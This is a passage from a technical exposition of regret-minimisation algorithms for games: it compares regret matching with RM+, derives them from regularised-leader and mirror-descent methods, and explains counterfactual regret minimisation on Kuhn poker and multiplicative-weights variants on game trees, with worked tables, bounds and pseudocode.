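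The delay grows with the number of rounds in which the action did badly. Suppose action A always yields 0, while action B yields −1 in rounds 1 to 100 and +1 in rounds 101 to 200.

| | RM | RM+ |
|---|---|---|
| B's total after round 100 | −99.5 | 0 |
| First round after round 100 with positive probability on B | 201 | 102 |
| Total payoff over 200 rounds | −0.5 | 98.2 |
| Regret after 200 rounds | 0.5 | −98.2 |

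Multiplicative weights is as slow to switch as RM, since it also gives B less than half of its probability until round 201. Neither rule has high regret, because A and B both earn 0 in total over the 200 rounds. RM+ does much better than it needs to for low regret.

RM+ also has regret of at most √(nT). The reset can only raise a total, so q(i) is never below the true regret for action i, and the right-angle argument applies to q without change. A brief rise in B's payoff causes a loss, but it makes the loss from the next one smaller. If B's payoff is +1 only in round 101 and then returns to −1, RM+ loses about 1.05 before it abandons B. These losses raise A's total from 0.5 to 1.55. If B's payoff is +1 for one more round later, the player shifts less probability to B and loses only 0.56.

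Under RM, a player who starts from the uniform strategy never has negative regret. Once some total is positive, (rₜ₋₁ + dₜ)·[rₜ₋₁]⁺ = ‖[rₜ₋₁]⁺‖² > 0 because dₜ is orthogonal to [rₜ₋₁]⁺, so at least one new total must also be positive. So in self-play, neither player's regret can offset the other's in the gap of the average strategies. With RM+, one player's regret can be negative and offset the other's, as the second column of the table shows.

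This advantage does not appear in the worst-case theory of zero-sum games, where neither rule is guaranteed to converge faster than order 1/√T. It does appear in some games outside that class. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) construct games with identical payoffs for both players in which RM needs exponentially many rounds to get near a Nash equilibrium and RM+ does not. RM is slow in these games because it stalls while the total regret of the one good action is still negative.

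### Scale invariance and the effective step size

Changing a game's payoffs from dollars to cents multiplies every total in RM and RM+ by 100, but the proportions stay the same, and so do the strategies in every round. Zhang and colleagues call a rule scale-invariant if multiplying all payoffs by any positive constant leaves its sequence of strategies unchanged. The polynomial rules all have this property, because the constant cancels when the player divides by the sum. AdaHedge has it too, but multiplicative weights with a fixed η does not. The regret bound still depends on the units, because it is proportional to the payoff range ρ.

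Zhang and colleagues cite Chakrabarti and colleagues' hypothesis that scale invariance is crucial to the speed of the regret matching family in practice. Scale invariance is especially convenient in sequential games, where a program runs one rule at each decision point and payoffs may be far smaller at some points than at others. A fixed learning rate that suits one decision point would then be wrong for another.

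RM+ does have something that acts like a learning rate, but the rule sets it from the payoffs. Let Sₜ be the sum of the totals q after round t. Because the totals before round t are Sₜ₋₁ times xₜ, the update is

Sₜ·xₜ₊₁ = [Sₜ₋₁·xₜ + dₜ]⁺.

When the sum changes little in one round, dividing by it gives

xₜ₊₁ ≈ [xₜ + dₜ/Sₜ₋₁]⁺.

This is close to gradient ascent with projection. The player takes a step in the direction of the payoffs, corrects it so that the probabilities still sum to one, and cuts off negative entries. The step size is 1/Sₜ₋₁. In round 1 the sum is zero, so the step is infinite, which is why the row player in the example jumps to a pure strategy. After that, the row player's steps under RM+ are:

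| Payoffs from round | Sum of the totals before the round | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 0.22 |

The sum can fall slightly, as it does between the third and fourth lines, but the Euclidean length of q never falls. Zhang and colleagues prove this using the fact that d is at right angles to q. The dot product of q + d with q therefore equals that of q with itself, and resetting negative entries to zero cannot lower it, so the new vector is at least as long as q. For n actions, the sum and the length differ by a factor of at most √n, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as roughly interchangeable.

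The length is at most the square root of Σₜ‖dₜ‖². Zhang and colleagues compare 1/length to the step size of adaptive gradient descent, which shrinks as past gradients add up. The step therefore depends on the payoff differences the player has seen, not on the number of rounds. If a player's actions all earn nearly the same, as they do near a fully mixed equilibrium, dₜ is close to zero and the step hardly shrinks. The schedule √(8 ln n / t) for multiplicative weights shrinks every round regardless of the payoffs.

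Starting the regret totals at a positive vector instead of zero would bring back a learning rate, because the inverse of the vector's length would set the size of the first steps. The algorithm would then no longer be scale invariant. Predictive RM+ is a variant that acts on a guess of the next payoffs. Unlike in RM+, the length of its regret vector can shrink, so the effective step can grow again.

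### Follow-the-regularised-leader and mirror descent

Follow-the-regularised-leader and mirror descent both lead to multiplicative weights. Farina and colleagues obtain RM from the first and RM+ from the second by using squared Euclidean length as the regulariser and applying the algorithms to the choice of half-space in Blackwell's game, rather than to the choice of strategy. The learner picks a vector θ with no negative entries, which fixes the half-space of vectors z with θ·z ≤ 0, and then plays each action with probability proportional to its entry in θ.

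Follow-the-regularised-leader chooses the θ that maximises

θ·rₜ − ‖θ‖²/(2η).

Each entry of θ can be maximised separately, and the solution is θ = η[rₜ]⁺. Dividing by the sum of the entries gives exactly the strategy of RM. Mirror descent looks only at the latest regret vector and penalises the distance from the current θₜ. It maximises

θ·dₜ − ‖θ − θₜ‖²/(2η),

and the solution is θ = [θₜ + ηdₜ]⁺. Starting from zero, θ is always η times the totals q, so the player's strategy is that of RM+.

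In both cases η multiplies all of θ by the same factor, which disappears when the player divides by the sum. The learning rate in the recipe is therefore a free constant with no effect on play. Farina and colleagues use this to get a tuned bound without tuning. The standard analysis gives, for every η,

R ≤ 1/(2η) + η Σₜ‖dₜ‖².

The strategies do not depend on η, so the bound holds for the η that is best in hindsight, which gives R ≤ √2·√(Σₜ‖dₜ‖²). The direct proof above gives this bound without the factor √2.

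The equivalence also explains why RM and RM+ retain different information about past regrets. RM, as follow-the-regularised-leader, keeps the full cumulative regret, including negative values, and applies the constraint θ ≥ 0 only when it chooses a strategy. RM+, as mirror descent, applies the constraint every round and discards the negative values. Optimistic gradient descent loses information in the same way.

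Whether follow-the-regularised-leader or mirror descent works better depends on what they are applied to. In earlier experiments by Farina and colleagues, follow-the-regularised-leader seemed to do better when applied directly to the players' strategies. When the two methods are used to choose half-spaces instead, follow-the-regularised-leader gives RM and mirror descent gives RM+, which is far faster in practice.

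## Counterfactual regret minimisation in sequential games

Multiplicative weights and regret matching both require the payoff that each action would have earned in every round. In a matrix game, the payoff matrix gives these values directly. In poker, a player acts several times in one hand, and an action's payoff depends on cards the player cannot see and on what both players do afterwards. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, defined a payoff for each action at each decision point, so that a separate copy of regret matching can run at each one. They also proved the theorem behind CFR, that low regret at every decision point implies low regret in the whole game.

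### Game trees and information sets

A sequential game can be represented as a tree in which every path ends in a payoff. Each position is defined by everything that has happened since the start, including the deal, and its branches are the actions open to whoever moves next. The mover is either a player or chance, which deals cards with fixed probabilities.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses Kuhn poker as its worked example. The game is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 then checks (stakes nothing more) or bets one chip. A player who faces a bet can call it with another chip or fold and lose the pot.

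| Play | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|
| Check, check | +1 with the higher card, −1 otherwise |
| Check, bet, fold | −1 |
| Check, bet, call | +2 with the higher card, −2 otherwise |
| Bet, fold | +1 |
| Bet, call | +2 with the higher card, −2 otherwise |

Kuhn poker has six possible deals and four decision positions after each, for a total of 24. A player who holds the King and faces a bet does not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the Queen, and so must use the same strategy in both cases. Those two positions form an information set. The game has twelve information sets, six per player, with two positions in each.

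CFR assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. All positions in a player's information set then share the same history of that player's own information sets and actions. Ordinary card games satisfy this, but some simplified versions of poker do not, because they discard earlier card information to save memory.

A behavioural strategy σ gives a probability σ(I, a) to each action a at each information set I. The probability of reaching a position h is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. For player i, this product has two factors. The player's own reach πᵢ(h) is the product of the player's own action probabilities, and the outside reach π₋ᵢ(h) is the product of the probabilities of the opponent's actions and chance events. Suppose player 1 holds the Jack, player 2 holds the King, and player 1 bets half the time. When player 2 faces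 the bet, the outside reach is 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12 and player 2's own reach is 1, because player 2 has not acted yet. Under perfect recall, a player's own reach is the same at every position in one of that player's information sets, so we can write it as πᵢ(I).

In a game without hidden information, such as chess, a solver can in principle work backwards from the end and choose the best move at each position. Hidden cards prevent this. Whether player 2 should call a bet with the Queen depends on how often player 1 bets with the Jack and with the King, which player 1 decides at two other information sets. *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation* (Strass, 2026) gives a small game in which a player's best move at one information set depends even on what the same player does at another, on a branch that chance has already ruled out.

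### Why whole plans do not fit in a table

Any such game can in principle become a matrix game. A row is then a complete plan that names an action at every information set in advance. In Kuhn poker each player has 2⁶ = 64 plans and the table has 4,096 entries, which is no trouble at all. But the number of plans doubles with every extra two-way decision. Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, points out that thirty such decisions per player already require a matrix of a billion rows by a billion columns. (Multiplicative weights can still run over whole plans without writing them out, as Farina notes in *Learning in extensive-form games*.)

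A behavioural strategy for the same game takes only thirty numbers, but payoffs are not linear in them, because the probability of a line of play is a product of several of these numbers. Payoffs are linear in the products πᵢ(I)·σ(I, a), which give the probability that the player's own choices lead to I and then to a. This representation is called the sequence form. Romanovskii, and later Daphne Koller and colleagues, used it to state a linear program whose size is polynomial in the size of the game tree. Burch judges that this program needs too much memory for poker, where the smallest commonly played variant has about 10¹⁴ information sets.

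### Counterfactual values and regrets

The counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σₕ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a),

where the sum runs over the positions h in I. Here u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking a at h when everyone follows the current strategies from then on. The value is counterfactual because its weights ignore the player's own reach, as if the player had deliberately steered towards I. The value of current play at I is v(I) = Σₐ σ(I, a)·v(I, a), and the counterfactual regret of action a in one round is

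r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I).

CFR adds these regrets over the rounds into a total R(I, a) and applies regret matching to the totals at each information set.

Take the King facing a bet, with both players playing uniformly. Player 1 holds the Jack or the Queen, each with an outside reach of 1/12, so the weights sum to 1/6. Calling wins 2 chips against either card and folding loses 1:

| | Counterfactual value | Regret |
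|---|---|---|
| Call | 1/6 · 2 = 1/3 | 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4 |
| Fold | 1/6 · (−1) = −1/6 | −1/6 − 1/12 = −1/4 |
| Current play (half and half) | 1/12 | |

From round 2 on, player 2 always calls with the King. The same calculation gives the first-round regrets at the other information sets. Each entry below is the regret for betting or calling, and the regret for checking or folding is its negative.

| | Jack | Queen | King |
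|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens: bet | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Player 2 after a check: bet | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| Player 2 facing a bet: call | −1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Player 1 facing a bet after checking: call | −1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

So in round 2 both players bet whenever they can, call with the Queen or the King, and fold the Jack.

Player 1 now never checks, so it never faces a bet after checking, but its regrets for that situation still change. When player 1 holds the Queen there, the outside reach is now 1/3, because player 2 bets after every check. Folding is worth −1/3. Calling is worth 0, since it beats the Jack and loses to the King, and the current strategy has the same value. The total regret for folding therefore falls from −1/12 to −5/12. If the weights included player 1's own reach, every regret there would be zero in this round, and player 1 could learn nothing about a line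 of play it had given up.

The outside reach contains the evidence about hidden cards. If an opponent bets mostly with strong cards, they are more likely to hold a strong card after a bet. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, ran a version of fictitious play on Kuhn poker that weighted the opponent's possible cards equally instead of by reach. Its duality gap was still about 0.33 after 2,000 iterations.

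### Why local regrets bound total regret

Suppose player i's current strategy in a given round is σ, and let σ\* be any other strategy for that player. The opponent's strategy stays fixed. Let Uₖ be player i's payoff from following σ\* for the first k decisions of a hand and σ for the rest. Then U₀ is the payoff of σ, and if player i never makes more than D decisions in a hand, U_D is the payoff of σ\*.

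The strategies behind Uₖ₋₁ and Uₖ differ only at the player's k-th decision. Both lead to an information set I of that kind with own reach π\*(I), the probability that σ\* makes the choices on the way there. At I, the switch changes the payoff, weighted by outside reach, from v(I) to Σₐ σ\*(I, a)·v(I, a). This is a change of Σₐ σ\*(I, a)·r(I, a). Perfect recall is essential here, because it ensures that each information set belongs to a single k and has a single own reach. Adding up the D steps gives

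U_D − U₀ = Σ_I π\*(I) Σₐ σ\*(I, a)·r(I, a).

The factors in front of r(I, a) are the same in every round. Summing over T rounds therefore replaces r(I, a) by the total R(I, a), and the left side becomes the player's regret against σ\*. An average over actions is at most the maximum, and π\*(I) lies between 0 and 1. For the best σ\* in hindsight, this leaves

total regret ≤ Σ_I max(0, maxₐ R(I, a)).

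This is the decomposition theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues. It holds however the opponent chooses its strategies.

The first round of Kuhn poker shows how much the last step loosens the bound. Player 1's best fixed strategy against uniform play is to bet with all three cards, so the exact formula gives a regret of 3/8, the sum of three regrets of 1/8. The theorem's bound adds the 5/12 of positive regret at the information sets after a check, which the best strategy never reaches, for a total of 19/24. For player 2, every information set is a first decision, so both calculations give 13/24. The two true regrets sum to 11/12, the duality gap of uniform play.

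### The bound and why it is loose

Suppose the payoffs of the game span a range ρ and no information set has more than |A| actions. A single counterfactual regret is then at most ρ in size. The right-angle argument for regret matching bounds the total at each information set by ρ√(|A|T). Adding these over the player's |I| information sets gives

total regret ≤ ρ·|I|·√(|A|T).

In Kuhn poker, ρ is 4, each player has six information sets, and |A| is 2. The gap of the average strategies is therefore at most 4 · 12 · √(2/T), or about 68/√T. This bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 46 million rounds. Rawat first measured a gap below 0.01 after 930 rounds, and measured a gap of 0.0090 after 2,000. The bound after 2,000 rounds is about 1.5, which is larger than the gap of uniform play.

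Part of the slack comes from treating every information set as if play always reached it. In any round, play can reach at most one of the m information sets that share a particular sequence of the player's own actions, so their outside reaches sum to at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their regrets then add up to at most ρ√(m|A|T), instead of m times ρ√(|A|T). Lanctot and colleagues (2009) proved a bound of this kind in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. In Kuhn poker, it replaces the 12 by 2√3 + √6 ≈ 5.9, which cuts the number of rounds needed for the guarantee from 46 million to 11 million.

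More of the slack comes from the factor π\*(I), which the theorem replaces with its upper bound of 1. Burch and colleagues restored this factor to the bound. The best fixed strategy can be pure, so it makes one choice at each of its own decisions and never reaches the branches that follow the other choices. The bound then grows roughly with the depth of the player's own decisions instead of their number.

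Burch's thesis tightens the bounds further by using the probabilities of the deal. For heads-up limit hold'em, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets), the bounds on the two players' regrets fall to 4,230√T and 8,292√T, more than 26,000 times smaller than the earlier ones. Even so, they guarantee an exploitability of a thousandth of a big blind only after about 4 × 10¹³ rounds. The bounds prove that the method converges and show how the computation grows with the size of the game, but they are no use for deciding when to stop. Burch suggests measuring exploitability periodically during the run, since one measurement takes about as much computation as one iteration.

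### One iteration

Each iteration traverses the whole game tree once. On the way down, the program multiplies the probabilities along the path to get the reach probabilities of player 1, player 2 and chance at each position. It reads the payoff at each terminal position, and on the way back up it averages payoffs over actions and deals. Each decision position then has the values needed to update its information set. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also describes the computation as a single traversal.

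In the pseudocode below, R holds the total regrets and S the running sums for the average strategy. Both start at zero. All payoffs are player 1's, so player 2's regrets have the opposite sign.

```
for t = 1 to T:
    for every information set I:
        σ(I) = regret_matching(R(I))
    walk(start, 1, 1, 1)
return S(I, a) / Σ_b S(I, b) for every I and a

walk(h, p1, p2, pc):
    if the game ends at h:
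        return payoff(h)
    if chance moves at h:
        return Σ_a prob(a) · walk(h+a, p1, p2, pc · prob(a))
    I = information set of h
    for each action a:
        if player 1 moves: value(a) = walk(h+a, p1 · σ(I,a), p2, pc)
        if player 2 moves: value(a) = walk(h+a, p1, p2 · σ(I,a), pc)
    v = Σ_a σ(I,a) · value(a)
    for each action a:
        if player 1 moves:
            R(I,a) += p2 · pc · (value(a) − v)
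            S(I,a) += p1 · σ(I,a)
        if player 2 moves:
            R(I,a) += p1 · pc · (v − value(a))
            S(I,a) += p2 · σ(I,a)
    return v
```

The walk visits two positions where player 2 holds the King and faces a bet. In the one where player 1 holds the Jack, p1 is 1/2 and pc is 1/6. Player 1 gets −2 if player 2 calls and +1 if player 2 folds, so the average v is −1/2. The update adds 1/12 · (−1/2 + 2) = 1/8 to the regret for calling. The position where player 1 holds the Queen adds another 1/8, for a total of 1/4. The code adds player 2's own reach to S once per position, so twice in a round, but this constant factor cancels in the final division.

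The program computes all the strategies before the walk starts, so they stay fixed during the walk and the updates are simultaneous. To alternate the updates, a program walks the tree once per player.

The time per iteration is proportional to the number of positions, and the memory needed is proportional to the number of actions over all information sets. A general program stores three numbers per action: the total regret, the running sum, and a temporary value for the current round. Burch describes how poker programs avoid storing the temporary value by walking the tree of public events and handling all of a player's possible private hands together at each point.

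### Why the average weights each round by own reach

The theorem that links regret to the duality gap concerns average strategies, and in a tree there is more than one way to average. Suppose that after T rounds a player picks one of the rounds at random and plays a whole hand with that round's strategy. Against any fixed opponent, this earns the average of the T payoffs, which is what the theorem requires. To write the same behaviour as one strategy, ask how the player acts on reaching I. Arriving there is evidence about which round the player picked. By Bayes' rule, round t has probability πᵢᵗ(I) / Σₛ πᵢˢ(I), so

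σ̄(I, a) = Σₜ πᵢᵗ(I)·σᵗ(I, a) / Σₜ πᵢᵗ(I).

The opponent's reach probability and the probability of the deal cancel because they do not depend on which round the player picked. The formula takes the unweighted average of the player's sequence-form strategies and converts it back to action probabilities at each information set.

Two rounds of play by player 1 with the Queen show how the plain and weighted averages can differ. In round 1, player 1 checks half the time and, after checking, calls a bet half the time. In round 2, it always bets at the start, though it would always call if it had checked. The plain average of the calling probabilities is 3/4. The weighted average is 1/2, because player 1 never checks in round 2, which gives that round weight zero. A player who picks one of the two rounds and follows its strategy also calls with probability 1/2, since it can face a bet after a check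 only if it picked round 1.

CFR's convergence guarantee applies to the average strategy, and Neller and Lanctot say the most common misunderstanding about CFR is that the final strategy converges. The guarantee also does little to constrain play in positions that the opponent's equilibrium strategy avoids. If the opponent reaches such a position by mistake, a Nash equilibrium strategy still secures the value of the game, but it may not fully exploit the mistake. Refinements such as sequential equilibrium require sensible play in every position, but Strass knows of no proof that CFR converges to such an equilibrium.

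### Other local rules

The decomposition holds for any sequence of strategies, not only those produced by regret matching, so each information set can use any rule with small regret, and different information sets can use different rules. If every local regret is of order √T, so is the total, as Farina and colleagues note. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) extends the decomposition to decision points where the player chooses from a general convex set and the losses are convex functions.

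Multiplicative weights is therefore a valid local rule, though it lacks the scale invariance of regret matching. The outside reach scales payoffs down by very different amounts at different information sets. In Kuhn poker, the King facing a bet has an outside reach of at most 1/3, and in a large poker game the reach of a late decision can be millions of times smaller. CFR+ runs RM+ at each information set and also changes the averaging and the order of the updates.

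### The 2007 poker experiments

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ positions and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Burch estimates that storing a single complete strategy takes 131 terabytes, even after merging equivalent situations. Like everyone working on the game at the time, they solved a smaller version, called an abstraction, in which players treat similar hands as the same. They kept the full betting rules and sorted card sequences into ten groups in each of the four betting rounds, according to the expected square of the probability of winning. Squaring gives higher values to hands that will become either very strong or very weak than to hands that stay mediocre. This abstraction had 1.65 × 10¹² positions and 5.73 × 10⁷ information sets, about a hundred times as many positions as any abstraction solved before.

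A full walk through such a tree is slow, so each iteration drew one random sequence of card groups for both players and visited only 18,496 positions. Two billion iterations took less than fourteen days on four processors. The table uses millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the small fixed bet. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

| Card groups per betting round | Exploitability within the abstraction | Iterations | Positions | Running time |
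|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 100 million | 6.45 billion | 33 hours |
| 6 | 3.1 | 200 million | 27.7 billion | 75 hours |
| 8 | 2.7 | 750 million | 276 billion | 261 hours |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2 billion | 1,646 billion | 326 hours (four processors) |

After 200 million iterations on the largest abstraction, exploitability was below 13 millibets, although the program had visited each position fewer than 2.5 times on average. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew linearly with the number of information sets, although the bound ρ·|I|·√(|A|T) allows quadratic growth. CFR needed only additions, multiplications and divisions at each information set. Geoffrey Gordon's Lagrangian Hedging, an earlier regret-minimising method for sequential games, had to solve a quadratic program in every round.

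In the full game, strategies from larger abstractions beat those from smaller ones. The ten-group strategy beat the five-group strategy by 20 millibets per hand and the eight-group strategy by 6. The eight-group strategy beat all four programs from the bankroll event of the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition, by 106 to 746 millibets per hand.

The exploitability figures hold only against opponents confined to the abstraction, and nobody at the time could compute a best response in the full game. Wins against other programs are weaker evidence, since a strategy can beat all of them and still lose heavily to an opponent that targets its flaws. A finer abstraction usually gives a stronger strategy, but Burch cites cases where refining the abstraction made the solution more exploitable in the original game. CFR can bring the error inside the abstraction as close to zero as the available computation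 allows, but it does not affect the error from merging hands that a player should treat differently.

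## Multiplicative weights on game trees

CFR works with any local rule that has small regret, so the simplest way to use multiplicative weights in a sequential game is to run it at every information set in place of regret matching. Two other methods treat the tree as a single learning problem. One runs mirror descent over whole-tree strategies, and the other runs multiplicative weights over complete plans without listing them. With the right regulariser, these two methods produce the same strategies.

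### Hedge at every information set

Hedge inside CFR updates each information set by

σₜ₊₁(I, a) ∝ σₜ(I, a) · exp(η vₜ(I, a)),

where vₜ(I, a) is the counterfactual value. These values include the outside reach, so their size varies across the tree. Let wₜ(I) be the sum of the outside reaches of the positions in I. If the game's payoffs span a range ρ, the values at I span at most ρ·wₜ(I). A learning rate fitted to each information set would have to grow as wₜ(I) shrinks, and wₜ(I) changes whenever the opponent's strategy does.

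When player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the King and faces a bet, calling earns 3 chips more than folding, so the log-odds of calling rise by 3η·wₜ(I) per round. If player 1 bets half the time, wₜ(I) is 1/6, and at η = 0.1 the calling probability takes 92 rounds to go from 50% to 99%. If player 1 bets 1% of the time, wₜ(I) is 1/300 and the same change takes 4,600 rounds. With regret matching, player 2 calls every time from the second round in both cases.

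Mistakes at rarely reached information sets also cost little, so a single rate for the whole tree still has a good guarantee. In the exact regret formula behind the decomposition theorem, the local regret at I has weight π\*(I), the probability that the best fixed strategy makes the choices leading to I. Hedge's local regret is at most (ln |A|)/η + (η/8) Σₜ ρ²wₜ(I)². Let M be the largest number of information sets that one complete plan can reach, counting every possible deal and opponent. The first terms then add up to at most M(ln |A|)/η. For the second, wₜ(I)² is at most wₜ(I), and π\*(I)·wₜ(I) is the probability of reaching I in round t. These probabilities sum to at most D, the largest number of decisions the player makes in one hand. Hence

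R ≤ M(ln |A|)/η + ηρ²DT/8,

and the best η gives ρ√(MDT(ln |A|)/2). *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) tunes one constant rate in this way, from the tree's size and depth and the number of rounds.

NormalHedge is a local rule that needs no learning rate. It plays each action with probability proportional to R⁺·exp(R⁺²/(2c)), where R⁺ is the positive part of the action's total regret and c is the number that makes the average of exp(R⁺²/(2c)) over the actions equal to e. Multiplying all payoffs by k multiplies c by k² and leaves the strategy unchanged. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) tests NormalHedge inside CFR. It notes that plain Hedge had performed better than regret matching in small games and worse in large ones.

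NormalHedge also gives zero probability to actions with negative regret, which plain Hedge never does. Zero probabilities allow pruning, which means skipping parts of the tree in some iterations. *Dynamic Thresholding and Pruning for Regret Minimization* makes pruning possible for Hedge by setting every probability below a moving threshold to zero. This raises the bound on the number of iterations by only a constant factor.

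### The sequence form

The other two methods use the sequence form, which makes payoffs linear by describing a strategy through the products

x(I, a) = πᵢ(I)·σ(I, a)

instead of the action probabilities. Let p(I) be the player's last action before I, and set x(p(I)) = 1 if there is none. The valid strategies are the non-negative vectors x that satisfy Σₐ x(I, a) = x(p(I)) at every information set. If player 1 in Kuhn poker bets the Jack half the time and calls half the time after checking, the entries for the Jack are 1/2 for betting, 1/2 for checking, and 1/4 each for folding and calling after a check. Dividing an entry by its parent's entry recovers the action probability.

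The expected payoff is x·g, where g(I, a) is the sum of the payoffs of all hands in which the player's last action is a at I, each weighted by its outside reach.

### Mirror descent with dilated entropy

Mirror descent maximises η x·gₜ minus a penalty for moving away from xₜ. In the sequence form, the penalty has to make this maximisation cheap over the whole tree. Dilated entropy does so by weighting the negative entropy at each information set by the player's own reach:

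ψ(x) = Σ_I α_I Σₐ x(I, a) · ln(x(I, a)/x(p(I))).

The weights α_I can be any positive numbers. The resulting penalty is Σ_I α_I·x(p(I))·KL(σ(I)‖σₜ(I)), so the penalty for changing a strategy is small at information sets that the player's own actions rarely lead to.

The program solves the problem from the bottom of the tree upwards. At a last decision, the solution is an ordinary Hedge step with rate η/α_I, and the maximum is x(p(I))·α_I·ln Z_I, where Z_I is the normalising factor. Because x(p(I)) multiplies it, this maximum acts as an extra payoff for the parent action. The full update is

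V(I, a) = gₜ(I, a) + Σ_I′ (α_I′/η)·ln Z_I′,

Z_I = Σₐ σₜ(I, a)·exp(ηV(I, a)/α_I),

σₜ₊₁(I, a) = σₜ(I, a)·exp(ηV(I, a)/α_I)/Z_I,

where I′ runs over the player's next information sets after a at I.

If every weight is 1, mirror descent differs from Hedge inside CFR only in the value that a later decision contributes to an earlier one. CFR uses the average payoff under the current strategy. Mirror descent uses (1/η) ln Z, which lies between that average and the payoff of the best action. Suppose both players play uniformly and player 1 checks the King and then faces a bet. Calling has a counterfactual value of 1/3 and folding has −1/6, so CFR adds 0.083 to the value of checking. Mirror descent with η = 1 adds 0.114, because its value accounts for the coming improvement in play after the check. Player 2 never makes two decisions in one hand of Kuhn poker, so the two algorithms are identical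 for player 2.

### Multiplicative weights over all plans

A complete plan can omit decisions that its earlier choices rule out. Player 1 then has three options for each card (bet, check then fold, or check then call), which makes 3³ = 27 plans instead of 64. In larger games the number of plans N is still exponential in the size of the tree. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* how to run multiplicative weights on all N plans in time linear in the number of sequence-form entries.

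A plan's total payoff is the sum of the totals Gₜ(I, a) over the actions it contains. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the plan's weight is the product of the numbers

b(I, a) = exp(ηGₜ(I, a)).

Player 1's 27 weights therefore depend on only 12 numbers. To turn weights into probabilities, the program also has to sum them, which it does with the recursion

K_I = Σₐ b(I, a) · Π_I′ K_I′,

where the product again runs over the next information sets. For the Jack this gives b(bet) + b(check)·[b(fold) + b(call)]. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each of the three options, and multiplying the results for the three cards gives the sum over all 27 plans. Such a sum is called a kernel, an inner product of two very long vectors that a program can compute from short ones.

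Farina and colleagues first obtain the probability of playing an action from two kernels, one with its entry b(I, a) and one with that entry set to zero. Doing this for every action would take quadratic time, but the ratios simplify to

σ(I, a) = b(I, a) · Π_I′ K_I′ / K_I,

so one pass up the tree is enough. At the start all the b are 1 and K_I counts plans. Player 1 therefore begins by betting each card with probability 1/3, not 1/2, because two of the three options start with a check.

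Each round multiplies K_I by the factor Z_I of mirror descent with all weights equal to 1. The two methods therefore play the same strategies in every round if they start from the same strategy, as Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024) note in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*.

Every guarantee for multiplicative weights in matrix games carries over to game trees, with N in place of the number of actions. Some last-iterate results also carry over. Replacing gₜ by 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ gives the optimistic version, whose total regret stays bounded. In Kuhn poker, the optimistic bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 3,200 rounds. The method still needs a learning rate suited to the payoffs of the whole game. Farina and colleagues ran the method on three- and four-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds. The largest regret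 of any player levelled off, but kept growing under CFR with either RM or RM+. At η = 10, the largest of the four learning rates tested, play diverged in three-player Leduc poker.

### How the bounds depend on tree size

The table compares the non-optimistic methods on two games. In the larger tree, the player sees one of ten signals before each of four decisions and has three actions at each. The tree has 279,310 information sets, but one plan can reach only M = 11,110 of them.

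| Method | Regret bound divided by ρ√T | Value in the larger tree | Rounds that guarantee a gap of 0.01 in Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching, original bound | \|I\|·√\|A\| | 484,000 | 46 million |
| CFR with regret matching, weighted by reach | √(MD\|A\|) | 365 | 11 million |
| CFR with Hedge, one rate | √(MD(ln \|A\|)/2) | 156 | 1.9 million |
| Multiplicative weights over plans | √((ln N)/2) | 78 | 1.2 million |

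Farina and colleagues list CFR bounds proportional to M, which make the kernel method look better by a factor of about √M. In the larger tree, the reach-weighted analysis removes most of that advantage, leaving a factor of √D = 2 over Hedge inside CFR. The factor is always at least √D, because N is at most |A|^M, but it can be larger, as for player 1 in Kuhn poker, where it is about 1.6 and √D is about 1.4.

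For a long time, bounds for mirror descent were much worse than those for the kernel method. Earlier proofs measured distances by the sum of absolute differences between sequence-form entries, and they needed weights α_I that grow with the size of the subtree below I. The first explicit bound for dilated entropy contained the factor 2^(D/2)·M, and a later regulariser reduced this to M. Fan and colleagues instead weight each difference by the probability that the opponent and chance lead to that entry, and take the maximum over the opponent's strategies. With this measure, every strategy has length 1, however large the tree. They prove a regret bound of √(2T ln N) for payoffs between 0 and 1 and every α_I equal to 1.

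They also prove that an adversary can force expected regret of order √(L·ln |A|·T) on any algorithm when all decisions have |A| actions, where L is the largest number of final actions that one plan can reach. In the larger tree, L is 10,000 and ln N is 11,110·ln 3, so the regret bound for multiplicative weights over plans is within a constant factor of the best possible. In general, the two bounds can differ by logarithmic factors.

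### Replicator dynamics in the sequence form

The replicator equation for matrix games does not work if each sequence-form entry simply takes the place of an action. Gatti, Panozzo and Restelli (2013), in *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games*, give an example where one step reduces the probability of an opening move to 0 but gives two of its continuations 1/2 and 1/6. Their remedy is to score an entry by the payoff of a complete strategy. Let x^(I,a) be the strategy that makes every choice leading to I and a with certainty and follows x everywhere else. Then

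dx(I, a)/dt = x(I, a) · [x^(I,a)·g − x·g].

Dividing by the parent entry turns this into an equation for action probabilities:

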